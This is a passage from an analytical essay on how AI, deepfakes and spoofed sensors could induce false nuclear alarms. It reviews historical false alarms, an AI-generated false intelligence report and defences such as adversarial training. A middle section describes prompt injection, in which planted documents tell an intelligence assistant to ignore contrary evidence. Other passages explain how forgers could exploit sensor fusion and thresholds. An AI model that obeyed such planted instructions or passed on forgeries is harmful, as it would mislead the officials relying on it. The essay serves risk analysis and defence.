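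Hart and Goldwater report that every command post decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors were detecting nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The officers could compare the sources because satellites and some radars sent data straight to all four command posts as well as through NORAD.

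An instigator would try to remove two of these clues by faking a plausible attack and showing it to everyone. Agreement between the sensors is harder to fake, because the instigator would have to tamper with both kinds of sensor or every route their data takes. The Strategic Air Command afterwards strengthened that check. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but under most conditions now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version first.

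On 3 June, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. The call automatically put the Pacific Command's airborne command post on notice to take off, and it took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that the alarm was false. Three days later, engineers deliberately reproduced the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, noted that this time officers had contained the problem without a threat assessment conference.

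The other side can see precautions of this kind. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction. A defence official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained privately to President Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

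Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, likewise told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues, according to the National Security Archive, that the outcome could have been worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation.

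The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the alarms show that the checks worked against random faults outside an acute crisis, while Sagan worries about conditions that an instigator would choose. Hart and Goldwater also questioned whether the officers could have recognised a real attack that arrived in the middle of the false data.

### Soviet and Russian warning

The alarm of September 1983 never reached the Soviet leadership, because Stanislav Petrov reported it as a malfunction. He did so despite a siren, a large red screen flashing the word "launch", and a computer confidence rating of "highest", according to Horowitz and colleagues. Petrov later said that he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and had "a funny feeling in my gut".

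Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning would not have protected against a careful deceiver for long. A deceiver could have shown hundreds of missiles instead of five, though that would have been harder to arrange. Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new, and a few years later it would have been more familiar and perhaps more trusted.

Petrov also made his decision in a tense year. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983. His case shows that an officer may doubt an alarm even when tension is high, though one man's judgement is little evidence of how others would behave.

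The alarm of January 1995 reached much higher in the chain of command. Scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. By most accounts the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch, though some analysts doubt that anyone in Moscow seriously considered firing. Within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. An instigator who forged a track, rather than launching a real rocket, could choose where it led.

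Soviet planners also built a system, called Perimeter, for the case in which no leader survived to decide. Accounts of it differ. As Horowitz and colleagues describe it, officers would switch it on in a crisis, and sensors would then look for the light, radiation, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check whether the military leadership was still in contact and wait for what accounts variously put at 15 minutes to an hour. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker would then have launched the rockets that transmitted the order to fire.

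On that description, a false missile warning alone could not have triggered Perimeter, because no explosion would have followed. The system might have made an induced false alarm less dangerous, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The danger would have been a real explosion, disguised as another state's attack, during a crisis in which communications also failed.

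Present-day Russian practice is much less clear. Russia's published policy on nuclear deterrence, revised in November 2024, lists conditions that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. They include reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia and reliable data about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border. The policy does not explain how officers establish that data are reliable, which an instigator would need to know.

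### Chinese warning

China has the radars and infrared satellites needed for independent confirmation, but Richter and Tom think it probably does not require such confirmation before a nuclear response. They point to the emphasis on speed in Chinese military writing. In November 2025, for example, China's National Defense University praised a Rocket Force research official for eliminating security measures that slowed command and control.

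They also warn that fusing sensor data can erode a two-sensor rule, much as lidar can outweigh the cameras in a self-driving car. Suppose a system scores infrared and radar evidence separately, each from 0 to 100. A strict two-sensor rule requires both scores to be at least 50, whereas a fused system might add them and raise a warning at 100. An infrared score of 95 and a radar score of 10 would fail the strict rule but pass the fused one, so an instigator could trigger a warning by thoroughly deceiving one kind of sensor. However, fusion copes better with noise and still works if one sensor fails.

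The evidence about China is thin, as Richter and Tom acknowledge. Much of it comes from technical journals, whose contributors naturally propose technical solutions and are unlikely to publish the rules for authorising a nuclear launch. Chinese writers know about the danger of false alarms. A 2021 article in the PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, cited those of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom would be more confident that China requires independent confirmation if they saw evidence that its officers receive the combined sensor results only as advice, or that separate programs assess the data from each kind of sensor.

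Confirmation is harder for weapons other than ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a large rocket, so satellites may not detect them, and they do not follow a predictable path. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect them mainly to shoot them down, which makes a mistake less dangerous. Russia's published policy leaves open a nuclear response to an attack with these weapons, so the lack of a good second sensor would matter more there.

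### A false report with an official format

An incident in spring 2026 shows how a single false source can pass for established fact. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the American military during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

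The claim came from a chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises the CNN investigation. An analyst with Special Operations Command Pacific used the chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo. It combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped produce it, and called the operation off.

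One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicted only a significant diplomatic incident, which seems the likelier result of one boarding. The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

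Commanders treated the report as ordinary intelligence because it looked like ordinary intelligence, which is the reaction a forger would want. In this case, though, nobody intended to deceive anyone, and no warning sensor was involved. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services had no shared guidelines for catching them.

An article in Eurasia Review describes a related, hypothetical failure in a military exercise. One AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The label "exercise" disappears along the way. The officer at the end sees three consistent documents that all derive from one invented event. In the terms of the worked example, the chance that all three are wrong is the chance that the first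 was wrong, rather than the product of three small probabilities.

### The leader

In his memoirs, quoted by the National Security Archive, former defence secretary Robert Gates gives the best-known account of a warning that nearly reached an American president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call from his military assistant, who said that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and decided to wait for confirmation before waking him. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to ring Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems were detecting no launches.

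Gates and the Archive date the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, puts it in June 1980. Gates was also retelling Brzezinski's story years later. If the account is roughly right, Brzezinski believed the report, was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and had asked his assistant to make sure that the bombers were taking off. He changed his mind because the sensors did not show the attack that appeared on the screens. If an instigator had deceived the sensors as well, the third call would have confirmed the attack.

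A president would still have had reasons to hesitate, such as the absence of any crisis that might explain an all-out attack, and the submarines that could retaliate later. No American president is publicly known to have faced the choice, so it is unknown how much those reasons would matter in the few minutes available. Because time is so short, some proposals would slow the decision down.

The steps that should stop a false alarm can fail for the same reasons, so multiplying their separate chances of failure can understate the chance of war. Suppose that the second sensor, the watch officers, the conference and the leader each stop nine false alarms in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only one false alarm in 10,000 gets past all four. But in a crisis, the same fear affects the officers, the commanders and the leader, and all of them may be looking at data that has passed through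 the same software. If each step then stops only half of the alarms that reach it, one in sixteen gets through, 625 times as many. A crisis therefore helps an instigator at every step, including those the instigator does not interfere with.

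## Does AI make catalytic war more likely?

AI has made it easier to forge evidence that a rival is about to attack, and military analysts now use software that could pass a forgery on to their superiors. Both changes make catalytic war easier to attempt. It is harder to judge whether they make it more likely to happen, because there is no public record of an AI-made forgery changing the readiness of a nuclear force. In 2008, a hoax phone call put Pakistan's air force on alert without the use of AI.

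Almost all participants in the debate expect humans to keep deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons, but disagree about how much protection this gives against attempts to deceive those humans.

### Johnson's three scenarios

James Johnson, who wrote *AI and the Bomb* (2023), has made the fullest case for worry. Many people thought catalytic war unworkable, partly because a terrorist group was unlikely to obtain a nuclear weapon. Johnson argued in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) that an instigator may no longer need one, because AI is opening easier ways to provoke two nuclear powers than acquiring a weapon or building a crude one.

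In his summary for the Modern War Institute, Johnson names three conditions that help an instigator: leaders receive more information than they can check, nuclear command systems depend more on automation, and convincing falsehoods are easier to make. People overloaded with data fall back on quick, intuitive judgement, and in a crisis they tend to see what they expect to see.

He then imagines three routes to war. In one, the double-sided attack, a non-state group convinces each of two rivals that the other is about to strike.

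He calls another scenario cyberterrorism against early warning. A third party floods social media and public mapping sites with false satellite pictures, 3D models and location data that seem to show State A moving its road-mobile nuclear missile launchers suspiciously. State B cannot tell whether the material is genuine, its generals press for action, and State B strikes first.

In the remaining scenario, State A wants two nuclear-armed rivals to fight. It hires hackers to make a deepfake, a realistic fake video produced with AI, that shows State B's commanders planning a first strike on State C. The hackers leak the video into C's AI-assisted system for collecting and analysing intelligence. C attacks, and B escalates because it fears losing its leaders and the advantage of moving first.

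The deepfake scenario is catalytic war in the strict sense, because an outsider wants the war and hides its part in it. It is also the scenario that depends most on AI, which both makes the forgery and processes it on the receiving side. A patient forger could have made false maps by hand, though far fewer.

The fakes in the launcher scenario don't deceive any early-warning sensor, and nobody sees a missile in flight. B acts on what it believes A is about to do, so it may have hours or days to check. Johnson accepts that the story could end differently if software exposed the fakes or if A reassured B through private channels. A state with its own spy satellites could also photograph the launchers' bases. The scenario is therefore most plausible between states that are close together and have few satellites, such as India and Pakistan.

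All three scenarios move quickly from alarm to attack. In the earlier example with vulnerable missiles, a government would strike once it was 60 per cent sure of an attack. Pictures of moving launchers could hardly make it that sure, since states also disperse launchers to protect them.

Johnson's real examples are modest, and neither led any military to move its forces. In 2014 residents of a Louisiana parish received fake text messages warning of toxic fumes from a chemical explosion. In 2017 a video on Russian social media claimed that an American bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania.

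He also cites research suggesting that people accept a forgery because it fits what they already believe, even when it is easy to debunk. That weakens the case that AI matters much, because a crude forgery that fits people's beliefs may work as well as a perfect one.

### A route around the sensors

Faking a missile attack requires deceiving satellites and radars, but a false report only has to reach someone who will pass it on. Large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, make such reports easier to plant. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist, writes in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that these tools require far less expertise than older methods, so more people can use them to spread falsehoods.

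A report planted on the public internet could reach a head of government through collection software, a language-model assistant, an analyst's report and a briefing. Information about its source could be lost along the way, much as the invented strike in the hypothetical military exercise lost its label.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, considers this indirect route an underestimated risk. He notes that the air force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and that many other networks and sensors feed into them. Leaders may therefore not know that AI has shaped their picture of events.

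A planted report can change how leaders interpret a later warning, even though it cannot make a radar detect missiles. Suppose again that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 periods without an attack. Suppose also that a forged report persuades leaders that an attack is ten times as likely as they had thought.

| | Before the forgery | After the forgery |
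|---|---|---|
| Crisis: leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Crisis: how sure they are once one sensor warns | 50% | 91% |
| Peacetime: leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Peacetime: how sure they are once one sensor warns | 0.1% | 1% |

In the crisis, one false sensor reading and one believed forgery leave leaders 91 per cent sure of an attack, as sure as they were in the earlier example when an instigator had spoofed both sensors. This assumes the forgery raises the odds of an attack tenfold, which is a lot to expect, but even a doubling would take leaders from 50 to 66 per cent. In peacetime the same forgery has almost no effect.

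A strict rule that two kinds of sensor must both detect an attack protects against fake videos, because a video doesn't count as a sensor detection. A fake video could still influence leaders who weigh everything they have heard that week.

### How well do the tools resist planted material?

An AI assistant that reads planted material may accept a false claim because many pages repeat it, or make its own mistake when it combines sources. It may also follow instructions hidden in a planted document, such as an order to ignore contrary evidence, because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

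The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how often this would work in military intelligence is mostly judgements and incidents, with few measurements. Shanahan wrote in September 2025, without citing a test, that even the most advanced models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, and a more capable assistant might be better at noticing that an alarming story has only one source.

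The chatbot error about the Chinese ship in spring 2026 is no test of resistance to deception either, because nobody had planted anything.

Even a good filter can fail if an instigator plants enough forgeries. If an assistant rejects 95 per cent of them, each has a 5 per cent chance of getting through. If an instigator plants 50, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 92 per cent. In practice, forgeries from one workshop may share a flaw, and a filter that catches one would then catch most of them. The rejected forgeries are also useful evidence. An analyst who sees only the one that got through has a single alarming report, but an analyst who also sees more than 40 rejected forgeries about the same launchers can tell that somebody is running a campaign.

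When forgery is easy, people also become less willing to believe what they see. If half of all leaked videos of plotting generals are genuine, an analyst has reason to take one seriously. If forgers then produce 20 fakes for every genuine video, the chance that a given video is genuine falls below 5 per cent. Analysts who understand this will discount such videos, so the danger may be greatest before they adjust.

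But people who doubt forged threats may doubt genuine reassurances too, such as the denial that exposed the 2008 hoax. In July 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers, a member of Congress and a state governor. According to The Cipher Brief's *Deepfakes and the War on Trust*, a few recipients replied. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the impostor wanted them to share information. A familiar voice is now weak proof of who is speaking, but people can still check by calling back on a known number.

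### Dumbacher on deepfakes

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees one danger inside the warning system and another outside it.

AI that interprets sensor data could falsely report an attack, and Dumbacher thinks White House advisers without extensive training might assume the report was right.

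A deepfake could reach the president directly. Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump and his advisers sometimes repost deepfakes. Officials trying to verify an attack might also check social media and foreign news for context and eyewitness accounts, and a forger could plant evidence there to support a false alarm.

Her examples are a 2022 video in which Ukraine's president seemed to tell Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and a 2023 video in which Russia's president seemed to announce full mobilisation. Both circulated widely, but neither showed a missile attack, and Ukraine went on fighting. They are much better evidence for her claim that deepfakes can mislead the public than for her claim that AI "can already deceive leaders into seeing an attack that isn't there".

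Another of her possibilities needs less deception, because the forger would only have to supply a false explanation for a real event. An American leader who had watched a deepfake might mistake a real Russian missile test for the start of an attack. Satellites and radars would both correctly detect the missile, so the two-sensor rule would not help. But as with the Norwegian rocket of 1995, radar would soon show where the missile was heading.

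Lin describes three scenarios of his own in the *Bulletin*. In *Introduction*, Drollette (2026) argues that recent history makes them plausible. Drollette points to an article by Polina Sinovets on Russia's claims in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to use a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material. Sinovets argues that Moscow used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare a justification for using a nuclear weapon. The aim was to deter attacks on 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrawing across the Dnipro river.

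That campaign resembles Herman Kahn's "arranged accidents", in which a large power fakes an excuse for its own action. It shows that a nuclear state will spread a false nuclear alarm in wartime. It provides little evidence about third parties, because Russia was already fighting the war and its officials made the accusation openly.

### What has changed since 2018

Researchers worried about manipulation before deepfakes were common. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn published a RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, for which they consulted experts on both subjects. Some of those experts thought that the main danger was an enemy subverting the AI, more than the AI failing by itself. A year later, Horowitz and colleagues were just as worried about deceptive inputs in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*

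Since then generative AI has made it much easier to deceive the people around a warning system, and AI has reached those people before it has reached the sensors. Horowitz and colleagues' forecast of slow adoption has held up fairly well for nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp said in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and had used AI for the first two in the war with Iran. The Pentagon had opened GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools, to its employees in December 2025.

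An instigator who wanted to exploit military AI in 2026 would therefore have found more of it in use among intelligence analysts than in missile-warning centres. The analysts' software also reads public sources, which anyone can add to.

### The sceptics

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that public debate has concentrated on the wrong danger. In February 2026 newspapers reported a King's College London study in which language models, playing governments in simulated crises, resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The article contends that no government will put a model in that position.

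One technical reason is that a machine trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand enemies manipulating its inputs, which has proved very difficult, and no data exist on how to fight a nuclear war.

The political reasons for not handing launch decisions to AI may be stronger. Leaders rarely doubt their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time, so a president who proposed handing over that decision would face an outcry. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone holds launch authority, and he has shown no wish to share it.

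Armed forces also have little use for AI in nuclear strikes. They want it for repeatedly finding and hitting moving targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. AI Frontiers cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

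This is a persuasive case that machines will not be launching nuclear weapons soon, but it is less persuasive about warning systems. A request for software that combines infrared and radar data need not mention nuclear decisions, and Chinese researchers have published work on combining such data. The technical argument also creates a problem for the sceptics, because if AI is too easy to manipulate to be trusted with a launch, an enemy may also be able to manipulate it in the more routine jobs that armies are giving it.

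AI Frontiers concedes much of what Johnson and Dumbacher fear. It accepts that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and expects such deception to grow. It also warns about hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors. Defenders may detect them so late that they have less than ten minutes to decide, rather than 15 to 30. An instigator who faked an attack by such weapons would have to sustain the deception for even less time, though the attack would still have to look large.

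Based on interviews, a closed workshop and scenarios, the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* reaches the related conclusion that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. An enemy can steal a model, corrupt its training data, spoof its sensors or cut its communications, but armies have long had to protect other computer systems against theft, tampering and disruption. Humans remain the most vulnerable part, since they already fall for phishing and impersonation.

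According to the Council, using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. The choice of target, the damage and the casualties matter instead. Workshop participants considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-enabled drones. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and regarded a nuclear response as politically unacceptable.

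These are the opinions of experts on NATO's conventional forces, and the workshop participants did not have to decide within ten minutes whether missiles were coming. The "no new kind" finding is still a useful corrective to Johnson, because all the deceptions in his scenarios have older equivalents, such as forged documents, hoax calls and false radar echoes.

An old vulnerability can still become more dangerous, as the Atlantic Council also says. Once forces depend on AI, interference with it can affect their ability to see and decide under pressure, and the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for human error. Complex systems also fail on their own, so commanders may find it hard to tell foreign interference from a malfunction. That uncertainty helps the instigator of a false alarm escape blame, but officers who suspect a malfunction are less likely to fire.

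The same confusion could arise without an instigator. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution worries that an autonomous program could malfunction or exceed its instructions and interfere with another country's nuclear command network. She says in the Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that the country under attack might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the interference.

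Two other writers are sceptical on narrower grounds. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes are getting easier to make and harder to spot, but recommends institutional safeguards instead of detection software. The call-back procedure that Pakistan did not use in 2008 was one such safeguard. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation and bargaining, which might make them wiser or more reckless.

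### What governments have said about AI in nuclear warning

According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), American early warning is already semi-automated, and AI could change how it processes, verifies and presents information. Some experts expect this to reduce accidental false alarms.

Accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems, although he thought its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration had begun. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 interview with two former American officials, described AI as starting to creep into command and early warning. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that in August 2026 the head of US Strategic Command listed AI integration among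 the Pentagon's modernisation efforts.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI in the nuclear command system. Scharre and Depp mention AI that helps protect nuclear command networks from hackers. This AI is in the command system, but it cannot report a missile. None of these statements shows that a learned classifier helps decide whether an attack is under way.

Governments have promised more about launching weapons than about detecting attacks. The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House text quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. A government could keep that promise and still let software alone control what appears on its warning screens.

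In 2022, France, Britain and the United States had gone further, promising in a paper submitted to the United Nations to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Informing a leader would normally include warning of an attack. But Shanahan notes that the paper did not mention AI, and that the US State Department dropped similar wording from the final version of its declaration on military AI.

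In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that states keep human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Three of them had made a similar promise in 2022, and a vote against this resolution does not prove that a state wants machines in charge.

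Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions nuclear warning. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

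At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, none of which has such weapons, warned that AI in nuclear command and "early warning systems" could increase the danger. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Human control of what?

The two camps agree on more of the facts than headlines suggest. Both accept that humans hold launch authority, that forgeries are getting easier to make, and that forgeries have fooled some leaders. They disagree about how much warning systems already use AI, which governments keep secret. Nobody knows how often a forgery would get past a nuclear state's internal checks during a crisis.

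The larger difference is over what human control achieves. AI Frontiers assumes that leaders will trust their own judgement over a machine's, while Dumbacher assumes that busy advisers will accept what the machine produces. Both could be right about the same government. A president who distrusts chatbots may still believe an intelligence report without knowing that a chatbot helped to write it, as American commanders did in the case of the Chinese ship.

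"Meaningful human control" can also be interpreted in different ways. One government might take it to mean that an officer examines the raw data, and another that a leader approves a recommendation. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged China and the United States to define the phrase jointly, so that they cannot use it to justify different degrees of automation.

Johnson assumes that leaders under pressure will believe the worst. Pakistan's leaders did so for a day in 2008 but did not attack. The officers who handled the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 doubted what their screens showed, though they were judging machine errors rather than a forgery designed to convince them.

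AI more clearly affects how many instigators try to start a war, and how often, than their odds of success. In the earlier table, a group with little to lose could tolerate a 20 per cent chance of exposure if its false alarm had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war. Few such groups could fake a massive missile attack, but many could make a fake video. If the video has only a one in 10,000 chance of starting a war, the tolerable chance of exposure falls to 0.2 per cent, and a group that cares about punishment at all should not try.

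A group that does not care could keep trying, and so could others. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. The one in 10,000 figure is invented, and a state that had already seen a hundred forgeries would be harder to fool with the next. Most of the risk would come from the few attempts that happened to coincide with a crisis.

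## What would make induced false alarms rarer or less dangerous?

Giving leaders more time to decide is the most dependable remedy, because a false warning of a missile attack is exposed once the predicted time of impact passes without a strike. Changes to the classifier or the sensors can make false alarms rarer, but many of them also make a real attack easier to miss. A state can accept a higher risk of missing an attack if its weapons would survive one.

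### Training the classifier to resist

Researchers have studied adversarial training more than any other defence against adversarial examples. Engineers take each training example, search for the small change most likely to mislead the classifier, and train the classifier to label the altered version correctly. In symbols, they choose the classifier's internal numbers *θ* to

minimise the average, over examples (*x*, *y*), of the largest *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

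*L* measures how wrong the classifier is about an input whose true label is *y*. Maximising *L* finds the worst change to the input within the limit *ε*, and the minimisation adjusts the classifier to withstand that change.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 picture classifiers that had this training, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary classifiers. In the last column, the ordinary classifiers have the same or a similar design.

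| Test | Classifiers | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack | Accuracy lost on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories, each number changed by up to 3% | 98 | 87% | 53% | 7.6 points |
| 10 categories, limit on the total change | 20 | 92% | 76% | 3.5 points |
| 100 categories, each number changed by up to 3% | 38 | 67% | 32% | 17.5 points |
| 1,000 categories, each number changed by up to 1.6% | 30 | 73% | 47% | 8.5 points |

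The training helps a great deal, since an attacker can usually fool an undefended classifier almost every time. But it leaves much of the vulnerability in place and reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. The most resistant classifier in the first test mislabelled about 64 ordinary pictures in every 1,000, while the best undefended one mislabelled 5, partly because it had a better design. A warning centre sees thousands of harmless events for every deliberate deception, so a similar loss of accuracy could cause more accidental false alarms than the number of induced ones the training prevented. A classifier with only two labels might lose less accuracy.

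Published results also tend to overstate how well new defences work. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a project that retested more than 50 defended classifiers with stronger attacks. In most cases the original tests had overstated the classifier's accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points. A government that buys a defended classifier therefore needs its own skilled people to test it with attacks.

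Adding random noise to the training examples takes less computation, but when Sutton and colleagues tried it, even large amounts barely reduced the success of deliberate attacks, and accuracy fell sharply.

Adversarial training also protects only against changes to the input about as small as those used in training, which are limited to *ε*. An instigator need not stay within that limit. A decoy that closely resembles a missile makes a large change to the sensor data from an empty sky, and no amount of this training will make the classifier reject it.

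### Certificates

A certificate offers something stronger, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label of a given input. One common method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier. The software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most frequent label. The guaranteed distance is

*r* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*a*) − Φ⁻¹(*b*)).

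Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and *a* and *b* are cautious estimates of the shares of copies with the winning and runner-up labels. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If *σ* is 0.5, *r* is about 0.64 when the labels split 90 to 10 and about 0.13 when they split 60 to 40.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that people misread these guarantees. A certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If an instigator pushes a harmless event far enough across the decision boundary, the classifier will label most of the noisy copies an attack too, and the false warning will come with a certificate. An officer could easily take the certificate as proof that nobody had tampered with the data. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where adversarial examples can and cannot be, so Cullen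 and colleagues would show certificates only to trusted users.

Some researchers think the only reliable signal is a missing certificate, meaning there is no guarantee that the verdict would survive a small change to the data. This would be useful in a warning centre. If a tiny change would turn "attack" into "no attack", the officers have a reason to wait for other evidence, whether the cause is a deceiver or bad luck. Checking many slightly altered copies of the data takes computing power, but computers can process them at the same time.

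Engineers can also design a classifier to give no label to inputs unlike anything in its training data, although a real nuclear attack would be unlike that data too.

### Secret and shifting thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret forces an instigator to guess or to probe, and physical probing would be slow and conspicuous, as the earlier examples showed. Changing the threshold makes the results of probing outdated. If the software picks a new threshold between 60 and 80 every day, an instigator who learned on Monday that 61 was enough may fail with it on Tuesday.

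But an event that scores 81 still sets off the system every day. Varying the threshold helps somewhat by forcing the instigator to produce a more convincing fake, but on days when the threshold is 80, the system misses a real attack that scores 75. The radio that deliberately made wrong choices to confuse a jammer had the same tradeoff. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding flaws in the system.

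### A system that is harder to alarm is easier to hide from

Suppose that harmless events score 30 on average and real attacks 70, both with a standard deviation of 10. An instigator can add 20 points to a harmless event's score. A rival hiding a real attack can take 20 points off its score.

| Warn at a score of | Ordinary event causes an alarm | Event altered by an instigator causes an alarm | Real attack missed | Disguised attack missed |
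|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 65 | 0.02% | 7% | 31% | 93% |

Raising the alarm threshold from 50 to 65 cuts the instigator's chance of inducing a false alarm from one in two to one in fifteen, but it raises an attacker's chance of hiding a real attack from one in two to fourteen in fifteen. The average scores for harmless events and real attacks are 40 points apart, and moving the threshold makes one kind of deception harder by as many points as it makes the other easier. At 65, a typical harmless event must gain 35 points to cause an alarm, while a typical attack must lose only 5 to escape notice. Adversarial training that guards only against false alarms has a similar effect, because it moves the decision boundary towards the real attacks.

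Better measurements can avoid the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks by moving the averages further apart. If real attacks averaged 90 and the threshold stayed at 60, an instigator would still succeed 16 per cent of the time, but a disguised attack would go undetected only 16 per cent of the time and an undisguised one almost never.

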